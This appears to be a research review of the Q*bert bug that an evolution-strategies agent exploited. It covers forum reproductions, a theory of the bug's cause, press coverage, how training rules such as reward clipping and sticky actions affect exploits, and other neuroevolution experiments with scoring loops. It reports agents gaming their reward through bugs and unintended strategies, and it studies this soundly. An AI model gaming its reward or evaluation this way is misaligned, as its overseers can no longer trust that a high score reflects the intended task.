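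How the strategy selects parents may explain why the policy stayed so unreliable. If the offspring late in training triggered the bug as often as the final policy did, about 213 of the 798 in each round would have hit it, but only 50 could become parents. Because each offspring plays only one episode, one that hit the bug because of a favourable start would rank as high as one that could do it from any start. Selection would then mostly favour offspring that collected points quickly once the bug was running, and only weakly favour those that triggered it reliably.

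### Luring Coily over the edge

The researchers picked out two behaviours in Q*bert. In the less spectacular one, the agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to finish the pyramid. It waits until Coily, the snake, is right beside it and jumps off the edge. Coily follows and falls, which earns the agent 500 points. The agent then reappears and repeats this.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues changed their explanation of why this works. In their February 2018 preprint, they wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump but earns enough points from killing the enemy to win it back, which would make this an unintended strategy. In the July 2018 conference version, they instead called it a known bug in which the game, for some reason, does not count the jump as a lost life.

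The later account fits the other evidence better. According to the Parker Brothers manual, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points, and the agent never completed a round. Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a catalogue of oddities in the cartridge, also credits a player named Tom E. Swingle with finding that Q*bert can jump off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. A patient player can score over 100,000 points this way without leaving the first pyramid. The catalogue lists the Freiburg variant separately because the agent jumped to the left, from the left-hand cube in the second row.

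By the definitions used here, this behaviour is a bug exploit unless the programmer meant the jump to go unpunished. The manual suggests that this was not the intent, since it tells players that a disc is the only way to get rid of Coily.

Neither version of the paper links the behaviour to a particular row of the table. A score of 16,675 could come from 33 snakes and seven cubes, or from four completed rounds with some extras.

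### The pyramid that does not end

In the second behaviour, the agent completes the first pyramid, but no new one appears. The cubes start to blink, Q*bert hops about with no obvious aim, and the score climbs until the episode reaches its time limit. According to TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug*, the blinking begins about 20 seconds into the published video.

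A score of 981,000 in 28 minutes is about 590 points a second, so the bug yields more points each second than the player gets for luring one snake. The "close to a million" total has no special meaning in the game because it depends on the 25,000-step limit. With twice the limit, the same policy would presumably have scored about twice as much.

The game can't display such a score. Lehman and colleagues note in their anecdote collection that the counter goes back to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over nine times in one episode. The total exists only as the sum of the rewards that the learning software recorded. If each reward had been the change in the displayed score, every rollover would have subtracted almost 100,000 points, and the total could never have passed 99,999. The software must therefore have corrected for the rollover.

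Some players who saw the video suspected a fault in the emulator. In an AtariAge forum thread started by LS650 (2018), one player thought faulty emulation was more likely than a program throwing away three lives in quick succession, finishing the pyramid on the last one and triggering something nobody had ever seen. In a second thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), a player who also wondered about an emulator bug had tried without success to move Q*bert after completing the level.

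Within about a month, a forum member called gsampson35 reported in the second thread that he had reproduced the bug on his own console and put a video online. He followed the agent's route through the pyramid, paused for a split second when the level ended and then started to move. His movement was limited to the bottom two rows.

According to Atari Compendium, without the short pause a red Coily appears and the next round begins as usual, both on a real console and in a current emulator. To get higher up the pyramid, the player has to jump while the cube under Q*bert is blue. Q*bert can escape on the remaining disc at the lower left, which carries him to the top, where a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets. The catalogue credits Glen Sampson, and the conference paper also mentions a reproduction on the original console. All three accounts may well go back to the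 same player. But one working reproduction on a console is enough to rule out the emulator as the cause, so the fault is in the cartridge.

Some players remembered the glitch from before 2018. One had seen it once on a real console without knowing what he had done to trigger it. Another, FujiSkunk, had seen it often enough to be sure that the fault was in the game. He recalled that it happened when he moved the joystick while the bonus was still counting, and that Coily was always on the pyramid. He usually fell off before he could use the glitch, and he never noticed the extra points. The players posted these memories after seeing the video, and nobody seems to have described the bug in public earlier, but their accounts make it doubtful that the Freiburg agent was the first player to trigger it.

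### A possible cause

The researchers gave no explanation for the bug. The most detailed one is a forum post from July 2020, in the thread that LS650 started. Its writer, who uses the name ChildOfCv, had looked at how the game uses the console's memory and proposed the following chain of events:

1. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions in memory, which it uses to draw the falling objects in each row. Directly after the list, at address D0 in hexadecimal, comes the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a round.
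2. Coily moves in a cycle of 14 numbered states, which count down. At state 7 the game picks the next square in Q*bert's direction, and at state 0 it puts Coily there.
3. When a round ends, the game sets the state to 32, which holds Coily still for a while. If Coily had already passed state 7, the countdown now passes it a second time. The game picks another square, starting from the one it had already chosen, and Coily advances two squares at once. Players knew this double move from the pause that follows the green ball.
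4. In the agent's game the round ended with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above. The double move would put Coily in row seven of a pyramid that has six.
5. The list of positions has no entry for a seventh row, so the game writes Coily's position into the next byte, which is the bonus timer. It keeps overwriting the timer, the countdown never gets to zero, and the round does not end.

The theory would explain the large number of points if the bonus keeps counting. It also explains why Coily vanishes from the screen while the sound of his hopping continues, since the game plays the sound when it picks a square, not when it draws him. It is consistent with FujiSkunk's memory that Coily was always present. It would also explain why the trained policy failed so often. The last hop has to come while Coily is in the right row and in the second half of his cycle, so a small difference in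 timing would make the attempt fail.

ChildOfCv does not explain why the player can still move Q*bert, or why the short pause matters. He called his idea just a theory and said he had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory. Anyone who did so could test the idea by watching the byte at D0 while the cubes blink, but the cause is not established until somebody publishes such a test.

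### How others told the story

The preprint appeared on 24 February 2018, and within a week the news had spread well beyond the field. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade Q\*bert, as saying that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that he would not expect it in the arcade version. He added that he was not familiar with the code of the Atari 2600 port, which Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* credits to Dave Hampton.

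The anecdote collection later made too much of Davis's remark. It presents the original developers' ignorance of the bug after decades of play as surprising, but mentions in brackets that they had worked on a different version of the game, and a programmer has no particular reason to know about a fault in somebody else's code for another machine.

The agent played the 1983 cartridge game, running in an emulator on modern computers, but several reports were also vague about this. The BBC wrote of an "updated version" and TechSpot of a port for the PC. An updated version could have introduced the bug, whereas the 1983 game had been in players' homes for 35 years.

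The collection by Lehman and colleagues kept the story in circulation. The editors drew 32 anecdotes about digital evolution from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups. They put Q*bert under "unintended debugging", where evolution exposes faults in software or hardware. The same group includes a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The winning designs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the landing was scored as perfectly gentle.

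The collection describes both Q*bert behaviours as bugs, in nearly the same words as the conference paper. The preprint describes one as a bug and the other as an unintended strategy. This difference reflects the researchers' own correction, though readers who know only the preprint could easily mistake it for an error in the collection. The collection also states that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 points, a figure that depends on which earlier agents one counts. Because the editors selected surprising cases, the collection can't show how often evolution finds bugs.

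Much of the press credited evolution. Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert* attributed the score to the evolution strategy, and Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* contrasted the method with standard reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) concluded more generally that people may need to limit which strategies an AI is allowed to use.

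The technology blog Geeks Are Sexy argued that reaching the bug requires choices that look poor at the time, so a reinforcement learning agent would soon have given up on that path, while evolution explored deeply enough to get past them. This misdescribes evolution strategies, which compare the total scores of whole games and do not work through sequences of choices. The premise is also doubtful. Deliberately losing three lives does look like a poor choice, but ChildOfCv's theory doesn't require it, and FujiSkunk did not think the number of lives mattered. The only step everybody agrees on is completing the first pyramid, which earns 3,100 points and which any competent agent would learn to do.

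The researchers had encouraged this reading by writing in their abstract that evolution strategies behave very differently from traditional RL and, on some games, learn to exploit the environment. They watched the evolved policies play and compared them with what was known about RL agents' behavior. They didn't train any RL agents themselves, so their experiment can't show whether one would have missed the bug under the same conditions.

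## Training and scoring rules that make a bug easier or harder to exploit

The Freiburg networks trained under different rules from most RL agents, and those rules may explain part of what they learned. Most of the rules are single settings in the software around the game. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that Atari papers should state these settings explicitly because they can change the results a great deal. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN is the natural comparison, since many later agents adopted its rules.

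### Reward clipping

DQN clipped rewards because point values differ enormously between games, and putting all rewards on one scale lets the same learning rate work for every game. Some earlier agents, as Machado and colleagues describe, divided each reward by the first one they received, which preserves the relative sizes of rewards within a game. Clipping loses this information, and as Castro points out, an agent trained on clipped rewards can't distinguish 1 point from 1,000.

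Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip, and they give this as the reason why their agents went after large bonuses in Space Invaders and Alien, sometimes at the cost of the main objective. An evolution strategy has less need of clipping, because it ranks the candidates' total scores and ranks have the same scale in every game. But each total still contains every reward at its full size. In Q*bert the difference looks like this:

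| Event | Points | Value in cubes, without clipping | Value in cubes, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cube changes to the destination colour | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Q*bert catches the green ball | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Q*bert catches Sam | 300 | 12 | 1 |
| Q*bert lures Coily off the pyramid | 500 | 20 | 1 |
| The player completes a round | 3,100 | 124 | 1 or more |

The last entry is uncertain because players describe the bonus as counting up after the round ends. If the game added it in 31 steps of 100 points, one per decision, an agent trained with clipped rewards would receive 31 rewards instead of one.

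Clipping would have made it much less attractive to lure Coily over the edge again and again, because the agent could be colouring cubes while it waits for the snake. At full value, it would have to colour more than 20 cubes in that time to earn more than it gets for the snake, but with clipping two would be enough.

If an agent trained on clipped rewards had found the bug that keeps the pyramid from ending, it would still have had good reason to use it. The exploit earned about 981,000 points in 25,000 decisions, or 39 points per decision. Nobody has published the individual rewards, so their number is unknown. The clipped total would be about 25,000 if some points arrived at every decision, and about 1,700 if they arrived once a second. Both are far above the 21 rewards for colouring the first pyramid.

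Clipping can also create unintended strategies. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that learned to avoid strikes in Bowling. The best human result, ten strikes in a row, leads to a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent earned more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

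### Discounting

Evolution strategies count a point in the last second of a game as much as a point in the first. DQN usually trains with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward 100 decisions ahead, or about 7 seconds, counts for 37 per cent of its value (0.99¹⁰⁰).

For an exploit that pays out continuously, the discount also puts a ceiling on the total. One point per decision, for ever, is worth

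1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

The first 459 decisions, which take about half a minute, supply 99 per cent of this sum. An exploit that lasts 30 seconds is therefore worth almost as much to an agent with this discount factor as one that lasts half an hour. At 39 points per decision, the Q*bert bug would have a discounted value of about 3,900 points, compared with 981,000 in the final score. If rewards were also clipped, the discounted value could not exceed 100.

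That would still beat ordinary play, in which a player who colours two cubes a second receives one clipped reward every seven or eight decisions, for a discounted value of about 13. So discounting gives an agent little reason to abandon a bug that is already producing points. It mainly discourages exploits that need a long preparation without points, because delaying the rewards by 30 seconds reduces their discounted value by 99 per cent. The Q*bert bug doesn't require such a wait, because colouring the cubes of the first pyramid earns points from the beginning.

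Researchers report undiscounted scores even for agents that trained with a discount. According to Machado and colleagues, agents generally score better when they train with a discount, although discounting discourages them from postponing points. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and evaluation, because an agent that is optimal for one need not be optimal for the other.

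### Ending an episode at the first lost life

In the 2015 DQN experiments, a training episode ended whenever the agent lost a life. Only the evaluation episodes covered the whole game. DQN's usual training target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), but the second term is dropped on the last step of an episode. When the agent lost a life in training, the network therefore learned towards r alone.

Suppose that an agent could give up a life and collect 2,000 points with the next one. If the episode continues after the lost life, the updates credit those points to the sacrifice, which makes it look worthwhile. If losing a life ends the episode, the points belong to a different episode and the sacrifice gets no credit for them, so even a single cube would be worth more. Ending the episode usually doesn't restart the game. In the version of this rule documented for EnvPool, a library for running many games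 at once, the emulator resets only when all lives are gone, so the agent still gets to practice the later stages of a game.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run across all the lives, so an agent could raise its score by sacrificing one. Whether this mattered for Q*bert depends on which version of their paper is right about Coily. If the game does not count the jump off the pyramid as a lost life, as the later version states, a rule that ends the training episode at each lost life would not have applied, and the agent could have kept collecting 500 points a time. With the endless pyramid, the rule would remove any reason to lose three lives on purpose, but an agent that lost them by accident could still complete the pyramid on its last life and find the bug.

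There is some evidence of how this rule affects scores, but none of how it affects exploits. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) suspected, but did not test, that the rule produces agents that are mainly good at avoiding death. They did notice that their simpler RL method, which ignored the number of lives, beat DQN in some games where it is easy to die. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the rule lowered performance, and recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro trained DQN five times with the rule and five times without it, and found that the rule could change scores a great deal.

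### Time limits

The first ALE experiments stopped an episode after five minutes of play (18,000 frames), as did DQN in 2015. Many later RL papers allow 30 minutes (108,000 frames). The Freiburg limit of nearly 28 minutes was much longer than the early limit and close to the later one.

Once an agent can repeat an exploit indefinitely, the points it gains equal the scoring rate multiplied by the time left. At about 590 points a second, an agent exploiting the Q*bert bug would have earned roughly 177,000 points under a five-minute limit and 1,060,000 under a 30-minute limit, ignoring the time needed to finish the first pyramid.

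The time limit affects training less than it affects the reported score. Canonical ES uses only the candidates' ranking, and an agent exploiting the bug passes the 16,675 points of the next-best Freiburg run in less than half a minute. A five-minute limit would have cut the reported score by more than four-fifths but left the exploit at the top of the ranking. For an RL agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the difference between five and 30 minutes matters even less during training, because almost all the value comes from the next half-minute.

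Time limits distort ordinary results in the same way. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that agents in easy games such as Atlantis never die, so they score about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Several leading agents had nearly identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all ran out of time. The researchers thought the best published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, was almost certainly a mistake, since nobody could earn that many points in half an hour.

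### Starting from a slightly different moment

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness. Its memory can hold different values when it starts up, and Stella imitates this with a random seed from the system clock, according to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). However, Machado and colleagues explain that ALE removes this variation, so every game begins in the same state.

No-op starts are a mild remedy, and the Freiburg and DQN experiments both used them. The agent does nothing for up to 30 actions, so that the enemies are in slightly different places when play begins. Thirty idle actions last half a second if each takes one frame, and two seconds if each takes four. If nothing important moves in that time, all episodes begin in practically the same position.

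This seems to have happened in Q*bert, where nine of the twelve Freiburg entries showed no variation. The network that found the endless pyramid was an exception, because whether it triggered the bug depended on the starting moment.

A no-op start also adds no randomness after the first two seconds. *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a method for finding successful action sequences in deterministic games, notes that random idle actions make a single memorised sequence fail but leave the rest of the game with plenty of determinism to exploit. Machado and colleagues make the same criticism and cite Q*bert as a game in which an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed series of actions. They credit this to a personal communication from Ziyu Wang and do not describe the bug or the agent. Their paper came out in 2017, before the Freiburg result became public, so at least some RL researchers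 already knew that Q*bert had exploitable bugs.

### A search that memorises the game

Machado and colleagues built a search method called the Brute to show how much a program can gain from determinism alone. It keeps a tree of every game it has played, in which each branch is an action and each node is the complete history up to that moment. It has no neural network and does not interpret the screen image.

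After an episode, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the best total recorded for each action along the path. In a deterministic game, one try of each action is enough. In the next episode it follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It takes random actions less often at points in the tree it has visited more, so it mostly extends sequences that already work.

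The researchers trained the Brute, DQN and a simpler RL method on five games for 50 million frames. They then repeated the experiment with a setting that sometimes ignores the agent's choice of action. The table shows average scores for the Brute and DQN:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, with random repeats | DQN, deterministic | DQN, with random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
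| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN by memorising a sequence of button presses. Randomly repeating actions cut the Brute's score by at least 60 per cent in all five games tested but hardly affected DQN. Q*bert was not one of the five games.

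Evolved networks can develop the same habit even though they receive the screen image. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier test by Hausknecht and Stone on 61 games, in which networks evolved in deterministic games lost much of their performance under mild randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but handled disturbances better.

### Sticky actions

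Under sticky actions, the setting that defeated the Brute, the emulator has a 75 per cent chance at every frame of carrying out the agent's new action and a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous one. If the agent holds each action for four frames, a new action starts on time in 75 per cent of cases, one frame late in 19 per cent, and later still or not at all in the remaining 6 per cent. The setting has no effect when the agent chooses the same action again.

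If each change of action has a 75 per cent chance of happening on time, a memorised sequence with 20 changes keeps its timing throughout in only 0.3 per cent of episodes (0.75²⁰). A policy that reacts to the screen can correct itself after a delay, which is why DQN did so well in the comparison.

Machado and colleagues use Q*bert to explain why they preferred sticky actions to other methods. Random actions would be unfair in this game because one wrong hop can take the player over the edge. A random delay would also be dangerous, since an old action might continue after Q*bert has landed on the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before landing, and the old action will very probably have stopped in time.

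Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not mention sticky actions, and the identical scores make it almost certain that they did not use them. The 2015 DQN experiments didn't either, because the setting did not exist yet. The Freiburg experiment therefore followed the same rule as the RL results of its time, but not the same rule as later ones.

Nobody has tested whether the Q*bert bug survives sticky actions, but it probably does in some form. According to the forum explanation, the last hop must come during a certain half of Coily's movement cycle, which lasts longer than a single frame. A human player has also reproduced the bug on a real console. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE, says in its *Environment Specifications* that 25 per cent was the highest probability of repeating an action at which human testers noticed no delay in the controls. A trick that a person can perform by hand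 should therefore still be possible, though less reliable. An evolution strategy would have more trouble finding it, because each offspring plays only one episode and random delays would add noise to the ranking.

### The defaults in 2025 and 2026

Sticky actions have been on by default since version 0.5.0 of ALE, but many experiments still run without them. According to the Farama Foundation, version 0.11 cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210 and kept only two families, with names ending in "v5" and "NoFrameskip-v4". The documentation calls the second family the most popular. The probability of a repeated action is 0.25 in the v5 family and zero in the v4 family, as a Farama Foundation table shows for Breakout, so a researcher who picks the popular family gets a deterministic game.

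Castro lists the other defaults as of October 2025. ALE stops an episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, and the common libraries all begin each episode with up to 30 idle actions. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two collections of ready-made RL programs, end the episode when the agent loses a life, but Gymnasium and Google's Dopamine do not.

Whether these libraries clip rewards is less clear. Castro's table lists clipping as on in all of them. But clipping is off in an example in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* that appears to reproduce the usual Gymnasium set-up, which suggests that Gymnasium's own preprocessing does not clip rewards. EnvPool also has clipping off by default. Two researchers who report using the standard settings may therefore have trained their agents for different goals.

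### SABER and the faults in the emulator

Machado and colleagues had kept the five-minute limit in their recommendations. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed removing it so that they could compare agents with human world records, which players had set over several hours. Their benchmark, SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for Reinforcement learning), uses sticky actions, gives agents no information about lives and lets them use all 18 joystick inputs. It ends an episode after five minutes without reward. Otherwise the game can continue for as long as the agent survives, in practice up to 100 hours.

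The researchers added the five-minute rule after finding by chance that BattleZone, and less often Yar's Revenge, could get stuck. When this happened, even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the episode, and a single case could ruin a whole training run. The rule also catches agents that never press the fire button in games that wait for it.

A second fault reset the score in Asterix. When an agent reached a million points, the emulator sent it a reward of minus one million, which returned the total to zero. An almost perfect agent then seemed to have a random score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent could finish with a higher score. The researchers found the same problem in Video Pinball and Defender. They advise watching for very large negative rewards and ignoring them, since no game in the set has a genuine reward below −1,000.

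SABER's rules would not stop an agent from exploiting a bug like the one in Q*bert. The agent keeps scoring on the endless pyramid, so it would never trigger the rule that ends a game after five minutes without a reward. At 590 points a second, it would collect about 212 million points before the 100-hour limit, over 200 times the Freiburg score. SABER limits the effect only when it averages results across games, where it caps each game's score at twice the human record.

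Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, to test how much the rules affect ordinary results. They scored it on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human world record is 100. Rainbow's originally published median over all games was 4.20 per cent. With sticky actions, the full set of inputs and no information about lives, the median fell to 2.61 per cent under the same 30-minute limit. They made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Without a time limit, the median rose slightly to 2.83 per cent, and the mean rose from 17 to 25 per cent because a few games went on much longer.

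### Expected effects on exploits

The table compares the Freiburg rules with those used for RL agents at the time. "Measured" means an experiment varied the rule or recorded its effect directly, and "reasoned" means the effect was inferred from how the rule works.

| Rule | Freiburg ES | Common RL practice | Expected effect on exploits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | None | +1, 0 or −1 | Clipping weakens exploits with rare, large rewards and does little against a steady stream | Reasoned; Freiburg ran no comparison with clipping |
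| Discounting | None | 0.99 per decision | Discounting weakens exploits that need long preparation without points | Reasoned |
| End of episode at a lost life | No | Yes in DQN and Rainbow | Ending the episode removes any gain from sacrificing a life | Effect on scores measured by Castro; effect on exploits reasoned |
| Time limit | About 28 minutes | 5 or 30 minutes | A longer limit raises the score of an endless exploit in proportion | Effect on ordinary scores measured by Toromanoff and colleagues; Q*bert figures reasoned |
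| No-op starts | Up to 30 | Up to 30 | Weak protection against memorised sequences | Measured in Q*bert: no variation in nine of twelve Freiburg entries |
| Sticky actions | Almost certainly none | None in 2015, 25 per cent in many later experiments | Sticky actions defeat memorised sequences and make timed exploits less reliable | Measured for the Brute in five games; effect on the Q*bert bug reasoned |

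## Other large neuroevolution experiments on Atari

The Freiburg result came from three training runs on one game. Other groups have evolved Atari players with different methods, budgets and rules, and several noticed strange ways of scoring. Their experiments give a rough idea of how often a search that uses only total scores ends in an exploit, although two of the larger experiments left out Q*bert.

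### Endless scoring loops in 2014

In 2014, four years before the Q*bert bug became public, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues compared four evolutionary methods on 61 games in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*. The simplest, conventional neuroevolution (CNE), keeps the network's structure fixed and changes its weights by mutation and by crossover, which mixes the weights of two parents. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that learns in which directions to add the most noise. NEAT changes weights and can also add neurons and connections. HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a much larger one.

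Each run tested 100 networks in each of 150 generations, for a total of 15,000 episodes. Episodes were limited to 50,000 frames, just under 14 minutes of play, so a run used at most 750 million frames. As at Freiburg, a network's fitness was its full game score from a single episode. The games were deterministic, with no idle actions at the start.

The researchers found what they call infinite score loops in three games. Only the frame limit kept the scores finite:

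- In Gopher, a HyperNEAT player defended its last carrot with reactions so quick that a person could hardly keep them up for long.
- In Elevator Action, a CNE player repeated a series of timed jumps and ducks that dodged bullets and defeated enemies.
- In Krull, a HyperNEAT player earned an extra life each time it survived one screen, lost a life on the way through the next, and arrived back at the first.

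Of the three, only the Elevator Action case looks like a possible bug. The player sometimes touches a bullet and starts the death animation but does not die. Hausknecht and colleagues note this on a University of Texas at Austin project page and wonder whether it is a bug in the game, but they did not follow it up. The Gopher player was very good at a game that doesn't end. The Krull loop is an unintended strategy as defined here. It follows the game's working rules, but Hausknecht and colleagues suspect a design flaw because most Atari games require ever higher scores for extra lives.

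Hausknecht and colleagues also describe two milder cases. In Beam Rider, a player moved the joystick quickly left and right to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. It had to leave this safe position to shoot, so it still scored less than the best human. In Kung-Fu Master, a CNE player sat still and attacked whatever came near. It scored 99,800 points, against a human record of 65,130. The researchers consider such play more or less expected from a method that optimises only the final score.

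Some of these scores depended little on seeing the game. The researchers trained some networks on random numbers instead of the game screen, with the same sequence in every episode, so these networks could only learn a fixed series of button presses. In Elevator Action, they reached 31,120 points with NEAT and 30,300 with CNE, almost as many as the 32,820 and 32,460 reached by networks that received the positions of the objects on the screen. The researchers do not say whether the blind networks used the same loop.

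In Q*bert, the eight combinations of method and input scored between 695 and 2,165 points. Finishing the first round is worth about 3,625 points, so these players probably never completed a pyramid. Without completing one, they could not have found the endless pyramid, however prone their methods were to exploiting bugs.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, asked whether evolution needs anything like a gradient to train a large network. They used DeepMind's larger Atari network, which has over four million weights, and a genetic algorithm with almost nothing in it:

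1. The algorithm creates 1,000 networks with random weights. Each plays one episode, and its fitness is the total score.
2. The 20 best become parents. This is truncation selection: everything below the cut is discarded, and the ranking within the 20 no longer matters.
3. To make an offspring, the algorithm picks one of the 20 at random and adds normally distributed noise to all its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.002. It does this 1,000 times. There is no crossover.
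4. The ten best networks each play 30 more episodes. The algorithm compares their averages with that of the previous champion and copies the winner into the next generation unchanged.
5. The new generation plays, and the process repeats until the frames run out.

As in OpenAI's program, random seeds replace long lists of numbers, but here they record how a network evolved. The first seed recreates the original weights, and each later seed recreates one mutation. A network produced by 500 mutations needs 501 seeds of 28 bits each, or about 1,750 bytes, while its four million weights would take up 16 million bytes. The list of seeds grows with the number of generations but not with the size of the network. However, a machine has to replay the mutations to rebuild the weights, and the method works only for networks that evolved in this way.

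Such and colleagues had computing time for 13 games. They chose five on which OpenAI's evolution strategy had done well, four on which it had done badly, and the first four of the remaining games in alphabetical order. Q*bert was not among the 13. They did five runs of one billion frames on each game, later extended the runs to six billion, and limited episodes to 20,000 frames. A billion frames took about an hour on 720 processor cores, or four hours on one powerful desktop computer.

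After one billion frames, the genetic algorithm beat DQN, A3C and OpenAI ES on six of the 13 games each. By six billion frames, its scores had risen in all 13 games and were still rising in most. The table shows seven of the games. The A3C scores come from about four days of training, so they differ from the one-day scores in OpenAI's comparison.

| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion frames |
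|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 | 80 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 |

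The paper reports no bug exploit or other unintended strategy. In theory, its algorithm should be better than an evolution strategy at keeping a rare exploit. Canonical ES discards the winning network after each round, but here the winner would have about 50 mutated offspring in the next generation. If that network triggered a bug like the one in Q*bert in only a quarter of its games, it would still have by far the best average over the 30 extra episodes, and the algorithm would keep it unchanged.

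A maze experiment in the same paper supports this reasoning. A simulated robot had to find a goal and was rewarded for its closeness to it. In eight of ten runs, ES got stuck before a narrow corridor, apparently because too many of the networks around its centre crashed into the walls. The genetic algorithm got through the corridor but failed at a later trap. Such and colleagues attribute the difference to ES improving the average reward of the networks it samples, while a genetic algorithm needs only one network that succeeds.

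### Random search as a baseline

The random search column reports a control in which the researchers drew networks from the same distribution as the genetic algorithm's first generation, let each play, and kept the best without mutating any. Random search used about as many frames as the genetic algorithm. That probably meant more than 50,000 networks per game, judging by how many generations the genetic algorithm completed.

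Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), OpenAI ES on three and A3C on six. The A3C figure is the least reliable, because A3C started from positions taken from human games, which is a harder test. One of those six wins was in Enduro, where both scores were poor (36 for random search and −82 for A3C). The genetic algorithm scored higher than random search in all 13 games, significantly so in nine.

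The best example is Frostbite, where the player must jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it. One untrained network made a series of 17 jumps, built the igloo, went straight in and then did the same on the next level. It scored 3,620 points, while DQN averaged 797 after a week or more of training. The network's median score was 3,170 over 200 games with different numbers of idle actions at the start, so its high score was not just luck in a single game. It was the best of a large number of networks, though, and the median result over the five random searches was only 1,164.

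Such and colleagues conclude that some Atari games are easier than they seem from the poor scores of well-known algorithms. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. A search method may therefore outscore a famous RL agent without being powerful, if good policies are common among random networks and it tries enough of them.

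The same control would be useful for exploits. If random networks occasionally trigger a bug, finding it takes little more than a large number of attempts. Random networks seem unlikely to trigger the endless pyramid, since they must first colour all 21 cubes, but a random search on Q*bert could test this with little compute.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), from the same laboratory at Uber, modified evolution strategies (ES) to reward novel behavior in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measure a policy's novelty as the average distance between its behavior and the most similar behaviors in an archive of earlier policies. One version uses only novelty. Another ranks candidates separately by score and by novelty, then averages the two ranks. A third starts with the score alone and shifts weight to novelty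 when progress stops. They report that the new methods escaped dead ends where plain ES got stuck, both on Atari and in a walking task.

Rewarding unusual behaviour could make the search either more or less likely to settle on an exploit. It sends the search into parts of a game that ordinary play seldom reaches, where bugs are more likely to have survived. Once a behaviour is in the archive, however, it is no longer new, and the reward then favours other behaviour. The novelty-only version still returns the highest-scoring policy it encountered, so an exploit found by accident would be the final result if it scored highest. This follows from how the algorithm works; Conti and colleagues did not set out to test it.

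### Programs that repeat one move

It is hard to tell from a neural network what an evolved player has learned. Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved short programs instead. Each program consists of up to 40 simple operations, such as the average or maximum of the pixel values, and has one output for every joystick action. The search keeps a single best program, makes nine mutated copies each generation and replaces the best one if a copy scores at least as well. It stops after 10,000 episodes, a short search compared with the other experiments.

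The researchers could read some strategies directly from the programs. In Kung-Fu Master, the program mostly repeats a crouching punch, with an occasional step to the side. It averaged 57,400 points, compared with 22,736 for a professional games tester. One of the researchers tried the punch by hand and did better than with normal play. In Centipede, an early program ignored the picture and pressed down, left and fire on every turn, which kept it in the bottom left corner, where few enemies reach it. Later programs dodged an approaching enemy and then mostly went back to the corner.

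Wilson and colleagues attribute the programs' simple strategies to the use of whole-game scores. A simple strategy that scores well on average beats a partly evolved complex one, so the search settles on it before a better one can evolve. They found exceptions such as Boxing, where the program reacts to its opponent and drives him against the ropes. In Q*bert, the programs averaged only 770 points.

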